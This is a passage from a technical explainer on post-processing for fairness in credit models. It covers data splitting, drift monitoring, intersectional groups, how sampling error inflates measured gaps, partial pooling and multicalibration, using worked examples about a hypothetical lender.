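It could also explain why small gaps widened. On the farm loans, gradient boosting originally predicted default for about 2% of businesses, which left little room for a gap. After adjustment it predicted default for 16% to 19%, and the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. Yet the predicted default rate for partnerships went from 65% of the rate for corporations to 104%, so these two groups became more equal in relative terms. One of the other widened gaps grew by only 0.001. Narla's advice to check the original gap before adjusting is sensible, but these cases are weak evidence that adjusting small gaps does harm.

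A fairer comparison would start from a model whose thresholds maximise balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges that the study lacks such a baseline. Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing step provides one, because it optimises the thresholds for the same objective with and without the constraint.

### The cost of setting records aside

Splitting the data leaves fewer records for each task. If the lender trains its own model and uses a 60/20/20 split, it has only 40 of group B's 200 repayers for fitting the threshold and 40 for testing it. At a true positive rate of 0.80, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.063 with 40 repayers and 0.028 with all 200. A lender that buys its scores has no model to train, so it can use half its records for fitting and half for testing, which gives a standard error of 0.040.

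Demographic parity is easier to fit on separate data because it doesn't require outcomes. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) trains a model on one sample with outcomes and fits the adjustment to a second sample without them. The lender could fit its thresholds to recent applicants whose loans are still running, and keep the records with known outcomes for training and testing.

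For criteria that need outcomes, cross-fitting makes better use of the data:

1. Set a fifth of the records aside for testing, and divide the rest into five parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the other four and use it to score that part.
3. Pool the scores and fit the thresholds to all of them.
4. Train the final model on all five parts, and use it with these thresholds.

Every score used for fitting then comes from a model that was not trained on that person's record. The lender fits B's threshold to 160 repayers instead of 40, which halves the standard error to 0.032. However, the lender must train five extra models, and it fits the thresholds to their scores but applies them to the scores of a sixth model, trained on a quarter more data. If the sixth model's scores are more extreme, the thresholds will be a little off. The theoretical guarantees for fresh data assume a single fixed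 model, so they don't apply exactly here, and the lender still needs the untouched test set.

Random forests allow a version that needs no extra training. Each tree usually trains on a random sample that leaves out about 37% of the records, so the program can score each person using only the trees that were not trained on their record. These "out-of-bag" scores would be a natural choice for the forests that went wrong in Narla's study, though Narla did not test them.

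### Monitoring after deployment

A test on held-out records shows how the adjustment works for people like those in the records, but later applicants may differ. Black and colleagues trained four models on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and applied them to a more rural part of the region. The gap grew for all four, and for logistic regression it rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. It also grew for all four when they trained models to predict income on data from California and applied them to Tennessee. These models used in-processing, but post-processing thresholds also depend on the population in the fitting records.

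Narla proposes monitoring the gap with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At each measurement, the monitor adds any excess over 0.11 to a running total, and it raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 each time and triggers an alert at the third measurement. In a simulation, the monitor flagged 9 of the 21 adjusted models almost immediately, because their gaps had never fallen below 0.1. It flagged five more after Narla made their gaps drift back towards the original values, and it never flagged the other seven. Narla chose the size of the drift, so the simulation shows how the monitor responds but not how often real gaps return.

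Real measurements are also noisier. If 50 repayers from each group applied every month and both groups had a true positive rate of 0.80, the measured gap would exceed 0.11 by chance about one month in six. A small lender should therefore combine several months or, like Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, raise an alert only when the confidence interval falls outside the permitted range.

The lender can measure approval rates immediately, but true positive rates only after the loans have run long enough to show who repays. Until then, it can watch each group's scores and approval rates for changes, which may be the first sign that the thresholds need refitting.

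## What happens when many identity groups are included

The invented lender has had only two groups so far, but a real lender may have to treat people fairly by sex, age, ethnicity and disability. Checking each attribute separately is not enough. In an example from *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), men and women receive positive decisions at the same average rate, 50%, and so do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. Yet lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women receive them less often than darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. If the lender approved 30% of the first two groups and 70% of the other two, and all four were the same size, its gap would be zero by sex and zero by skin tone, but 0.40 between the highest and lowest of the four groups. Researchers call this pattern fairness gerrymandering.

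The lender can look for it by treating each combination of attributes as a separate group, known as an intersectional group, with its own threshold. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, suggest that keeping small groups separate is safer in post-processing than in training. They say that merging a small group with a similar larger one can be better in training, because there may be too few records to learn the small group's patterns, but that post-processing is less prone to overfitting because it learns only one or two parameters per group. They did not test this advice on thresholds or flip probabilities.

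The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of groups, and fewer records are available to fit each one. The fairness gap also becomes a maximum over a larger number of noisy estimates. The advice addresses only the number of parameters.

### How quickly groups multiply

Each yes/no attribute doubles the number of intersectional groups, so d attributes produce 2^d groups. The table is based on a hypothetical 10,000 records, half of them from borrowers who repaid, spread evenly over the groups.

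| Yes/no attributes | Groups | Thresholds | Flip probabilities | Repayers per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 156 |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 512 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 5 |

For a given target rate, each threshold depends only on its own group's records. With ten attributes, the lender would set each threshold from about five repayers. It would still learn far fewer numbers than the 10,689 in the small neural network described earlier, but that total is a poor guide to how well it can estimate any one threshold.

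Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, note that directly extending Hardt and colleagues' method to k overlapping groups requires a separate threshold for each of the 2^k intersections. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* notes that the number of fairness constraints also grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

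Real groups vary in size much more than those in the table. The Adult census data have 48,842 records, but *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found combinations of race and sex with fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band with only one person. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) notes that most intersections are empty in finite samples, so nobody can estimate a rate for them.

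Very small cells can also prevent a classifier from matching rates exactly across groups unless it randomises some decisions. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, one group has two actual positives and the other has three. The true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. Without randomising, the classifier can match the rates only by approving all the positives or none of them.

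A lender could instead require equality for each attribute separately. For d yes-or-no attributes, Yang and colleagues count 2d groups, which is 10 for five attributes. But a classifier can meet this requirement through gerrymandering, treating each group equally overall while treating people with certain combinations of attributes worse. If the lender included every group that any subset of the attributes can define, there would be 3^d groups, or 243 for five attributes, since each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified.

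### How chance widens the largest gap

Suppose every group has a true positive rate of 0.80, so there is no real gap. A rate measured on m repayers has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/m). The fairness gap is the highest measured rate minus the lowest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, it averages 1.13 standard errors for two groups and 4.32 for forty.

With 10,000 records split into two equal groups, each group has 2,500 repayers and a standard error of 0.008, so the expected apparent gap is 0.009. With 40 equal groups, each has 125 repayers and a standard error of 0.036, and the expected apparent gap is 0.155, about 17 times as large. The gap grows by a factor of 4.5 because the groups are smaller, and by another factor of 3.8 because it is measured between the highest and lowest of 40 estimates instead of between two.

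| Groups | Repayers per group | Standard error of each rate | Expected apparent gap | Worst-case bound on each rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| 40 | 125 | 0.036 | 0.155 | 0.180 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.057 | 0.28 | 0.300 |

This lender treats every group identically, but an auditor who accepts gaps below 0.1 would nearly always fail it when comparing 40 groups and pass it when comparing two. Narla found a milder form of this problem in the COMPAS data, where groups with fewer than 30 test records determined the gap.

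Lum and colleagues showed by simulation that this is a general problem. They split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, gave each group a known true rate, and averaged 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. All six summaries of group differences they tried, including the largest gap, overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. They warn that a model can look less fair by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

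Bootstrap intervals work for the difference between two chosen groups, but they can overstate the variance across many groups because resampling adds sampling error to the error already in the records. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups that all performed equally and computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. In 1,000 runs, none of the intervals contained the true value of zero.

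Their remedy subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured rates. For the 40 equal groups, both are expected to be 0.0013, so the expected result is zero, as it should be. For bootstrap samples, the amount to subtract is almost twice as large. With this larger correction, between 93.0% and 99.7% of the intervals contained the true value, depending on the scenario. On the Adult data, ordinary intervals indicated definite differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

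The largest gap also doesn't show how the groups in between fare. Wang and colleagues compare two sets of three groups, one with true positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 and the other with rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Both sets have a gap of 0.7, although the middle group fares very differently. The more groups there are, the more of them this measure leaves out, so a lender should also publish every group's rate with its uncertainty.

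### Correcting a gap that does not exist

Fitting a threshold for each group can turn apparent gaps into real ones. Suppose the lender with 40 identical groups adjusts each group's threshold until every measured true positive rate is 0.80. Each group's real rate now differs from 0.80 by roughly the sampling error in its 125 repayers. The real rates were equal before the adjustment, but now the highest and lowest are about 0.155 apart.

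On a test set of the same size, the fitting errors and the test errors combine, and the expected gap rises to 0.155 × √2, or 0.22. It would have been 0.155 if the lender had kept one threshold for everybody, so the separate thresholds overfit even though each group has only one parameter.

Setting a separate threshold for each group in effect replaces the real differences between groups with fitting errors. This helps only if the groups' real rates vary by more than the standard error of the measured rates, which is 0.036 with 40 groups and 0.008 with two. Almost any gap worth correcting is larger than 0.008.

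### Why cell size matters more than the number of groups

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound from the earlier section extends easily to many groups. Equalised odds involves 2K cells, one for repayers and one for defaulters in each group, so the lender divides δ among them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured rate, at every threshold and in every cell, is then within

√(ln(4K/δ)/(2m))

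of the true rate, where m is the number of records in the smallest cell. The last column of the table above gives this bound for δ = 0.05. A gap compares two rates, so it can be wrong by twice as much, or 0.36 with 40 groups.

The number of groups, K, appears in the bound only inside a logarithm. Going from 2 groups to 40 raises the bound from 0.032 to 0.180, mostly because each cell has fewer records. The smaller cells multiply the bound by 4.5, while the logarithm multiplies it by only 1.26. If the lender collected enough records to keep 2,500 in every cell, the bound with 40 groups would be only 0.040.

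The sampling term in Yang and colleagues' guarantee also grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and shrinks as the smallest group gets larger. They think the dependence on the smallest group is unavoidable because controlling a fairness violation requires estimating it.

Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah prove in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* that fairness on the training records can carry over to the population for exponentially many pairs of groups, even if the number of records grows only polynomially. In practice, this is useful mainly when groups overlap and share records. A lender with 1,024 groups that don't overlap would still need 128,000 repayers to have 125 in each.

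### Equalised odds and the weakest group

Extra groups cause the most difficulty for equalised odds. This criterion requires every group to have the same true and false positive rates, so those rates must be achievable for all the groups. Adding a group can only shrink the set of such rates or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the vendor supplies only yes-or-no decisions, and the lender adds a group C with 20 repayers and 20 defaulters in its records. The model approved 9 of these repayers and 4 of the defaulters, so C has a false positive rate of 0.20 and a true positive rate of 0.45. With only A and B, the best common point was (0.20, 0.60), and the lender made 420 mistakes about their 1,400 applicants. Adding C's 40 records moves the best common point to (0.20, 0.45), and the lender makes 525 mistakes about the same 1,400 applicants, an increase of 105.

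C may be no harder to classify than B. If their real rates are the same, there is about a 13% chance that 9 or fewer of C's 20 repayers would pass. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one has a measured rate this low is 74%. To equalise the measured rates, the lender would lower the true positive rates of A and B to 0.45 while C's real rate stayed at 0.60, creating a real gap of 0.15.

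Equal opportunity and demographic parity are less vulnerable. Each requires the groups to share only one rate, so if scores are continuous, the lender can add C without moving the thresholds for A and B. Adding C may change which shared rate minimizes the lender's loss, but a group of 40 people has little effect on that choice. Most of the sampling error then affects C itself.

More groups can also mean a larger gap to correct. In Cruz and Hardt's census income data, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 across four racial groups and 0.16 across the two largest.

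### Stability from ignoring differences

Reject-option classification avoids most of the sampling problem because it merges all groups into two classes. If the lender sorts its 40 groups into two classes of 20 groups each, each class has 2,500 repayers, and the class rates are as precise as they were with two groups.

In exchange for this precision, the lender overlooks gaps within each class. The fitted θ would work about as well on new records as on those used to fit it, but a gap between older and younger women, for example, could remain in both sets. A check that compared only women with men would miss it.

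### Experiments with several attributes

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) compared post-processing with other approaches for two protected attributes at once. They tested 11 methods on five datasets of 7,214 to 48,843 records, using four kinds of base model and 20 random splits into 70% training and 30% test records. Each dataset had two yes/no attributes, such as sex and race, giving four intersectional groups. They used three measures of the largest gap between any two groups, which gave 60 combinations of dataset, model and measure.

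The table gives the results for the three post-processing and three in-processing methods. The changes are averages relative to the unadjusted model, and a negative change in the gap is an improvement.

| Method | Combinations in which the gap narrowed | Change in true positive rate gap | Change in accuracy, one attribute | Change in accuracy, two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised-odds flipping (post) | 85.0% | −0.037 | −0.013 | −0.012 |
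| Calibrated equalised odds (post) | 61.7% | −0.022 | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| Reject-option classification (post) | 6.7% | +0.069 | −0.056 | −0.051 |
| Prejudice remover (in) | 75.0% | −0.046 | −0.003 | −0.014 |
| Adversarial training (in) | 36.7% | +0.046 | +0.002 | 0.000 |
| Meta fair classifier (in) | 28.3% | +0.048 | −0.063 | −0.079 |

Equalised-odds flipping narrowed the gap more often than any of the in-processing methods, though the prejudice remover, which adds a fairness penalty to training, reduced the true positive rate gap by more on average. Going from one attribute to two reduced accuracy for all three in-processing methods but for none of the post-processing ones. This somewhat supports the idea that small adjustments work well with extra groups.

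However, the number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation. Reject-option classification learns the fewest parameters and did worst. Reweighting the training records, which means retraining the entire model, narrowed the gap in 90.0% of combinations, more often than flipping did. There were also only four groups, which would have about 1,800 records each in the smallest dataset if they were equal in size.

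Chen and colleagues also adjusted for one attribute and measured the effect on the other. The gap in the neglected attribute widened in 57.5% of cases on average across the 11 methods, in 22.5% for equalised-odds flipping and in 85.0% for reject-option classification. They attribute the 85.0% to which people are close to the threshold. White women and non-white men each belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group, so their predictions tend to be uncertain. A rule that favours women in uncertain cases therefore approves more white women and refuses more non-white men, which widens the gap by race.

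Wang and colleagues varied the number of groups directly. On Californian census records, they trained models that treated Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. They kept only groups with at least 300 people, including at least 30 positives and 30 negatives. They ran five random splits and measured the gap between the narrowest groups, whichever grouping the model had used.

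The most detailed group labels did not always give the smallest gap. In predicting long commutes, the smallest gap from any method, 0.03, came from an in-processing method that used two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one. This result supports their concern about training with many groups, but it does not test the exception they make for post-processing, because none of their methods simply set thresholds on a fixed model's scores.

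The nearest was Yang and colleagues' "plug-in" method, which trains a model of the probabilities once and then adjusts the decision rule for each group. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, with four groups defined by race and sex, the unadjusted model had a gap of 13.9 percentage points. The plug-in method had a gap of 18.2 points, and the four other methods had gaps of between 2.8 and 6.7. But the plug-in method used logistic regression and the unadjusted model was a neural network, so their gaps are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues also measured average scores instead of decisions, which may not show the effect of a threshold.

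Yang and colleagues compared the plug-in method with a version that retrains the model in every round, using demographic parity as the constraint on four datasets. When they considered each attribute separately, the plug-in method appeared to violate the constraint more often on test records. They suspect that errors in the estimated probabilities are the cause. In their guarantee, these errors add up over the groups and count more for small groups, so a base model that predicts badly for small groups can undermine even an adjustment with few parameters.

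In the experiment that included every group defined by a subset of the attributes, the two versions did about equally well. However, the measure in that experiment multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the records. Xian and colleagues also weight gaps by group size for online comments that mention several religions, because estimates for rare combinations vary so much. Weighting makes results steadier but can hide serious unfairness. If a cell holds 1% of the population, its weighted gap can never exceed 0.01, so it would pass a tolerance of 0.10 however badly the lender treated its members. For this reason, Woodworth and colleagues define their measure by the rates within each cell.

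The plug-in method also lost most of its speed advantage over retraining. On the Adult data, the plug-in method took 8.5 seconds and retraining took 424 when each attribute counted separately. With all the combinations of attributes, the plug-in method took 700 seconds and retraining took 817.

These experiments support the claim that having few parameters keeps post-processing robust, but only for equalised-odds flipping with four fairly large groups. The arithmetic above gives good reason to doubt the claim for 40 small groups. Cruz and Hardt's comparison cannot show whether the claim holds as the number of groups grows, because the income data had 1.6 million records and sampling error was small even with four groups.

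A lender can test this more directly on its own records by keeping one base model, merging its finest groups into 2, then 4, then 8 larger ones, and refitting the thresholds each time. At each level, it would measure the variance between the finest groups on validation records and subtract the part due to sampling error. If the remaining variance starts to rise as the groups get smaller, the lender is fitting thresholds to noise and should use the coarser grouping.

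## Adjustments for overlapping and very small groups

A lender that can't fit a separate threshold for every small intersectional group also has to use records from people outside the group. Its assumptions about the group depend on whose records it uses.

### Merging groups and minimum sizes

The simplest option is to merge a small group with a larger one and give both the same threshold. This assumes that their true positive rates are about equal at any threshold. Suppose a group with 20 repayers has a true positive rate of 0.60, and the lender merges it with a group that has 180 repayers and a rate of 0.80. The merged rate is 0.78, which hides the gap of 0.20 between the two groups.

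The lender can also set a minimum size and leave smaller groups out of the fitting and the audit. It still decides their members' loan applications using the general threshold. The minimum should apply to each cell, such as the repayers in a group, because a large group can contain few repayers. Estimating a true positive rate of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.05 requires 64 repayers, and a standard error of 0.03 requires 178.

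Researchers often accept less. For example, Wang and colleagues' minimum of 30 positives gives a standard error of 0.073. Narla's minimum of 30 test records removed Asian and Native American defendants from the calculation of the reported gap for COMPAS. A lender that sets a minimum should at least publish the names and sizes of the groups it leaves out.

Some methods divide groups further. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* splits each group into ability bands so that it compares people only with others of similar ability. Narrower bands make the comparison fairer but may leave some bands with no records from a small group. The paper therefore advises against fine divisions when samples are small or groups are very unequal in size.

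### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between merging a group and treating it alone. It pulls the group's observed rate towards the overall rate, and it pulls harder when the group has few records. For a group with m positives and an observed rate r, and an overall rate R, the estimate is

(m × r + k × R)/(m + k).

Here k is the weight, in number of records, given to the overall rate, which is known as the prior. If 6 of a group's 10 repayers pass, the overall rate is 0.80 and k is 30, the estimate is (6 + 0.80 × 30)/(10 + 30) = 0.75. With 300 repayers and the same observed rate of 0.60, the estimate would be 0.62.

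The value of k depends on how much the groups' true rates differ. In the usual statistical model, these rates have a standard deviation of √(R(1 − R)/(k + 1)), which is about 0.07 for k = 30. The lender can estimate this spread by subtracting sampling error from the variance between groups, as Lum and colleagues do, and then solve for k.

To set a threshold, the lender pools the small group's rate with the overall rate at each candidate threshold. Suppose the target is 0.80. Without pooling, the lender would lower the small group's threshold until 8 of its 10 repayers passed. With pooling, suppose the lender has lowered the threshold enough for 7 to pass, and the overall rate at that threshold is 0.83. The pooled estimate is (7 + 30 × 0.83)/40, or about 0.80, so the lender stops there.

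Pooling works well if the small group resembles the others. If its true rate is 0.80, the typical (root mean square) error of the estimate falls from 0.126 to 0.032. If its true rate is 0.60, the typical error is 0.155 with or without pooling. But the unpooled estimates then err in both directions, while the pooled ones average 0.75 and usually hide most of the gap. If the lender has reason to expect a gap, such as the group's short credit histories, it shouldn't pull the group's rate towards everybody's. It could pull it towards the rate of a more similar population instead, such as all older women when the group is older women of one ethnicity.

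### One number for each overlapping group

Many groups are small only because the lender has combined several attributes. In the earlier example, ten yes/no attributes produced 1,024 intersections of about five repayers each. Used one at a time, the same attributes define only 20 groups, such as women and men, with 2,500 repayers each.

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to equalize true positive rates, false positive rates, error rates or approval rates across k overlapping groups needs only k numbers, one for each group. A person's threshold depends on the sum of the numbers for the groups they belong to.

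For equal opportunity, λ is an extra penalty for refusing a repayer from that group:

1. If each mistake costs 1, refusing an applicant with score p has an expected cost of p, and approving them costs 1 − p.
2. Add up λ for the applicant's groups, and subtract the average of this sum among all repayers. Call the result S.
3. Refusing the applicant now costs p(1 + S).
4. Approval is cheaper when 1 − p < p(1 + S), so the threshold is 1/(2 + S).

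Suppose λ is 0.3 for women, 0.2 for people over 60 and zero for everyone else. If half of all repayers are women and a quarter are over 60, the average to subtract is 0.20.

| Applicant | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Younger man | −0.20 | 0.556 |
| Older man | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Younger woman | 0.10 | 0.476 |
| Older woman | 0.30 | 0.435 |

Two numbers produce four thresholds. Raising λ for women has the same effect as lowering it for men, so ten yes/no attributes require only ten of the 20 numbers.

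The program starts with every λ at zero, raises λ for groups whose true positive rate is too low, recalculates the thresholds and repeats. The final rule uses the thresholds from one round, picked at random. A test on Pennsylvanian census records equalised false positive rates instead, across groups defined by sex and race. After 2,000 rounds, the largest violation fell to 0.0098, just inside the limit of 0.01. But the measure weights each gap by the cell's share of the population, so a large gap in a small cell can count as a small violation.

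This search treats each score as the person's true chance of repaying and calculates the groups' rates from the scores, without using outcomes. If scores are too low for older women, the calculated rates for both women and older people are wrong. The proof therefore requires scores that are correct on average in many overlapping sets of people: each group, the people whom any competing model would approve, and the people whose sum of λ exceeds any given level. For groups that don't overlap, calibration within groups ensures the last condition.

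If the scores meet these conditions up to an error of α, the rule's error rate exceeds that of the best fair competing model by at most 5α + 4√α. This bound is 45 percentage points for α = 0.01 and 4 points for α = 0.0001, so the guarantee is useful only for extremely accurate scores. The census experiment worked with ordinary gradient boosting, which doesn't meet these conditions, and this suggests that they are stricter than most applications need.

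The additive rule also does not guarantee equal rates for intersections of the listed groups. In fairness gerrymandering, for example, older women may do worse even though every listed group has the same rate, and the program then leaves every λ at zero. If the lender has enough records to estimate the rate for older women, it can fix this by listing them as another group, which adds only one number.

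### LinearPost and several criteria at once

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* presents a similar method, LinearPost, that also handles more than two decisions. For each decision, it adds a "fairness risk" to the expected loss, then picks the decision with the lowest total. To compute the fairness risk, it multiplies the probability that the person belongs to each group by a weight for that group and decision, then sums the results over all groups. A linear program finds the weights.

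For example, suppose an applicant scores 0.45, so the expected loss is 0.55 for approval and 0.45 for refusal. For demographic parity, the weights on approval might be −0.06 for women and −0.05 for people over 60. The total for approving a woman over 60 is then 0.44, which is less than the 0.45 for refusal, so she gets the loan. For a younger woman the total is 0.49, so she is refused.

Equal opportunity compares groups such as "women who will repay". The lender can't know who belongs to such a group when it decides, so LinearPost uses each applicant's estimated probability of belonging. Errors in that estimate limit how closely the groups' rates will match. Errors in the expected losses reduce accuracy, especially when the permitted gap is small.

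Jiang and Dobriban extended their method of choosing target rates to several protected attributes and several criteria at once. They warn that noise in small samples can make it impossible to satisfy all the fairness constraints together. Adding a constraint for each attribute makes this more likely.

### Multicalibration

The lender can correct the scores for many groups together instead of changing the thresholds. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, and the collection can include any group that a simple rule, such as a small decision tree, can pick out. The guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a fixed share of the population.

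Recalibrating each group separately doesn't achieve this when groups overlap, as Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, points out. An older woman belongs to two groups, which may need opposite corrections. The original algorithm makes one correction at a time:

1. Sort the scores into bins, for example ten.
2. In every combination of group and bin, compare the average score with the share of positives.
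3. If a difference exceeds the tolerance, shift the scores of those people by that difference.
4. Repeat until no difference is too large.

To score a new applicant, the lender must apply the same corrections in the same order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores the corrections as a list for this purpose.

Suppose 400 applicants score 0.60, with 100 in each combination of sex and age group. Sixty younger men, 80 younger women, 40 older men and 60 older women repay.

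| Correction | People | Records | Share who repaid | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women at 0.60 | 200 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 2 | Over 60 at 0.60 (now only men) | 100 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 3 | Over 60 at 0.70 (all women) | 100 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 4 | Women at 0.70 (now only younger) | 100 | 80% | 0.80 |

All four scores are now right, although the lender listed only women and people over 60. But if 80 younger men, 40 younger women, 40 older men and 80 older women had repaid, both listed groups would have a repayment rate of 60%, and the algorithm would leave the scores unchanged.

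Each correction shifts the scores of a share q of people by δ, the amount by which their average score was wrong. In the population, this reduces the mean squared error by qδ², so the process must end.

Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates need not be a sign of discrimination. They imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are excellent, yet on sunny days the forecaster had predicted a higher chance of rain for the first city. A lender that wants equal error rates still has to adjust its thresholds after correcting its scores.

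### The records it needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of records needed to reduce multicalibration error to ε grows as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. The best guarantee for the original multicalibration algorithm grows as 1/ε⁷. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 100 records for ordinary calibration, 1,000 for multicalibration, and 10 million under the original algorithm's guarantee. Adding more groups raises the requirement only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

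With very few groups, estimating every intersection separately takes fewer records. It requires about 2^k/ε² records for k overlapping groups. At ε = 0.1, that is 800 records for three groups but 102,400 for ten.

These figures are less helpful for small groups than they seem, because ε also limits errors weighted by group size. To guarantee that scores are off by at most 0.1 on average in a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the lender needs ε = 0.001, which could require a billion records.

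Okoroafor studies collections with too many groups to list. An algorithm that finds miscalibrated groups through an ordinary training routine needs about d/ε³ records, where d is the VC dimension of the collection, while one that goes through all the groups needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, the first needs about 20,000 records and the second about 3,000. Okoroafor also proves that measuring the multicalibration error of an existing score can be computationally harder than learning a new multicalibrated score. A lender with 20 listed groups avoids this problem because it can check each one in turn.

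### Why many rounds overfit

In the worked example, the first correction used 200 records and the others 100. Each correction can split people with the same score, so later corrections may depend on fewer records. The lender also uses the same records to choose its next correction, so it may correct differences that exist only by chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one record can influence the result.

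Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) use a different safeguard at Meta. Their paper, *MCGrad*, presents an algorithm that finds the miscalibrated groups itself, given only the features that define them. In each round, it trains a set of small decision trees on those features and the current score, then adds their corrections. On a census income dataset, it ran for 35 rounds. Although this is still post-processing, the default settings of 94 trees per round and up to five values per tree allow as many as 16,450 learned numbers, more than in the small neural network described earlier.

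MCGrad stops as soon as another round would increase the loss on validation records, and if the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original scores. It also requires more records for a correction where scores are close to 0 or 1. Near a score of 0.01, each correction must be based on about 2,000 people, since a smaller set could easily contain no positives by chance.

### Does it improve on an ordinary model?

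In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular data, images and text, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. They measured the calibration error of the worst-off group. On tabular data, the algorithms did not improve on simple neural networks, which were already fairly well calibrated in every group.

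These adjustments helped badly calibrated models. On a survey of medical spending, the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error for naive Bayes from 0.287 to 0.104. But isotonic regression, fitted once to everybody without using groups, reduced it almost as much, to 0.122. For the neural network, the original algorithm raised the worst group's error from 0.086 to 0.104 and lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. The algorithm gave identical results for all six kinds of base model, which suggests that the chosen settings used every record for the corrections and left none to train a base model.

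Results were better on images and text, where Hansen and colleagues had more records. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, once from 0.07 to 0.02. For toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. The algorithms needed extensive tuning to avoid overfitting.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) fits a single set of shallow trees whose inputs include group membership and the base score. The corrected models had lower error than the uncorrected model on every dataset but one, where the uncorrected model's error was already low.

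Tax and colleagues disagree with Hansen and colleagues about isotonic regression. On 11 tabular datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, isotonic regression by 10% and the original multicalibration algorithm by 1%. Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. MCGrad reduced the error by 3% on a dataset of 11,079 records, 4% on one of 30,000 and 93% on one of 3.2 million. The choice of base model may also contribute, because MCGrad's trees can improve on logistic regression simply by predicting better.

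However, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live use in Meta's products. All 27 already used boosted trees, so a weak base model can't explain the results. The tests measured prediction quality rather than calibration by group, so they show that the method doesn't harm accuracy in large systems but provide little evidence about its effect on small groups.

### Choosing by group size

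The first four rows of the table assume a prior worth 30 records. With a prior worth 100, the boundaries of 30 and 270 would become 100 and 900.

| Records in the cell | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | General threshold, with individual review of close cases | One record moves the rate by more than 0.10 |
| 10 to 30 | Partial pooling towards the most similar larger group | The prior outweighs the group's own records |
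| 30 to 270 | Partial pooling | The group's own records count for 50% to 90% |
| More than 270 | Separate threshold | Pooling would change little |
| Hundreds in each listed group, few in the intersections | Additive thresholds, or LinearPost for more than two decisions | Each number draws on a whole group's records |
| 100,000 or more in the whole dataset, with scores wrong in different ways across groups | Multicalibration with early stopping, then thresholds | Smaller datasets have shown little benefit over simple recalibration |

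A lender can combine these methods, for example by using additive thresholds for most people and adding a separate adjustment for any intersection with more than 270 repayers. For equalised odds, the lender should judge a group's size by its number of repayers or defaulters, whichever is smaller. A group with 300 repayers and 12 defaulters has enough records for a reliable true positive rate, but too few defaulters to estimate its false positive rate without pooling.

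## When group membership is unknown, wrong or may not be used

Group thresholds, flip probabilities, reject-option classification and recalibration by group all require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. Adding identity groups makes this harder because the lender must ask about more sensitive matters, such as ethnicity, religion and disability, and some answers will be missing or wrong. If its records of each attribute are right for 95% of people, and errors in different attributes are independent, the lender will place 77% of people in the correct intersectional group when it uses five attributes and 60% when it uses ten.

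Measuring a gap between groups and fitting the adjustment require group membership only for a sample of past records. Applying a different threshold to each group requires it for every new applicant and lets it affect the decision. The law treats using group membership in decisions more strictly than using it for measurement and fitting.

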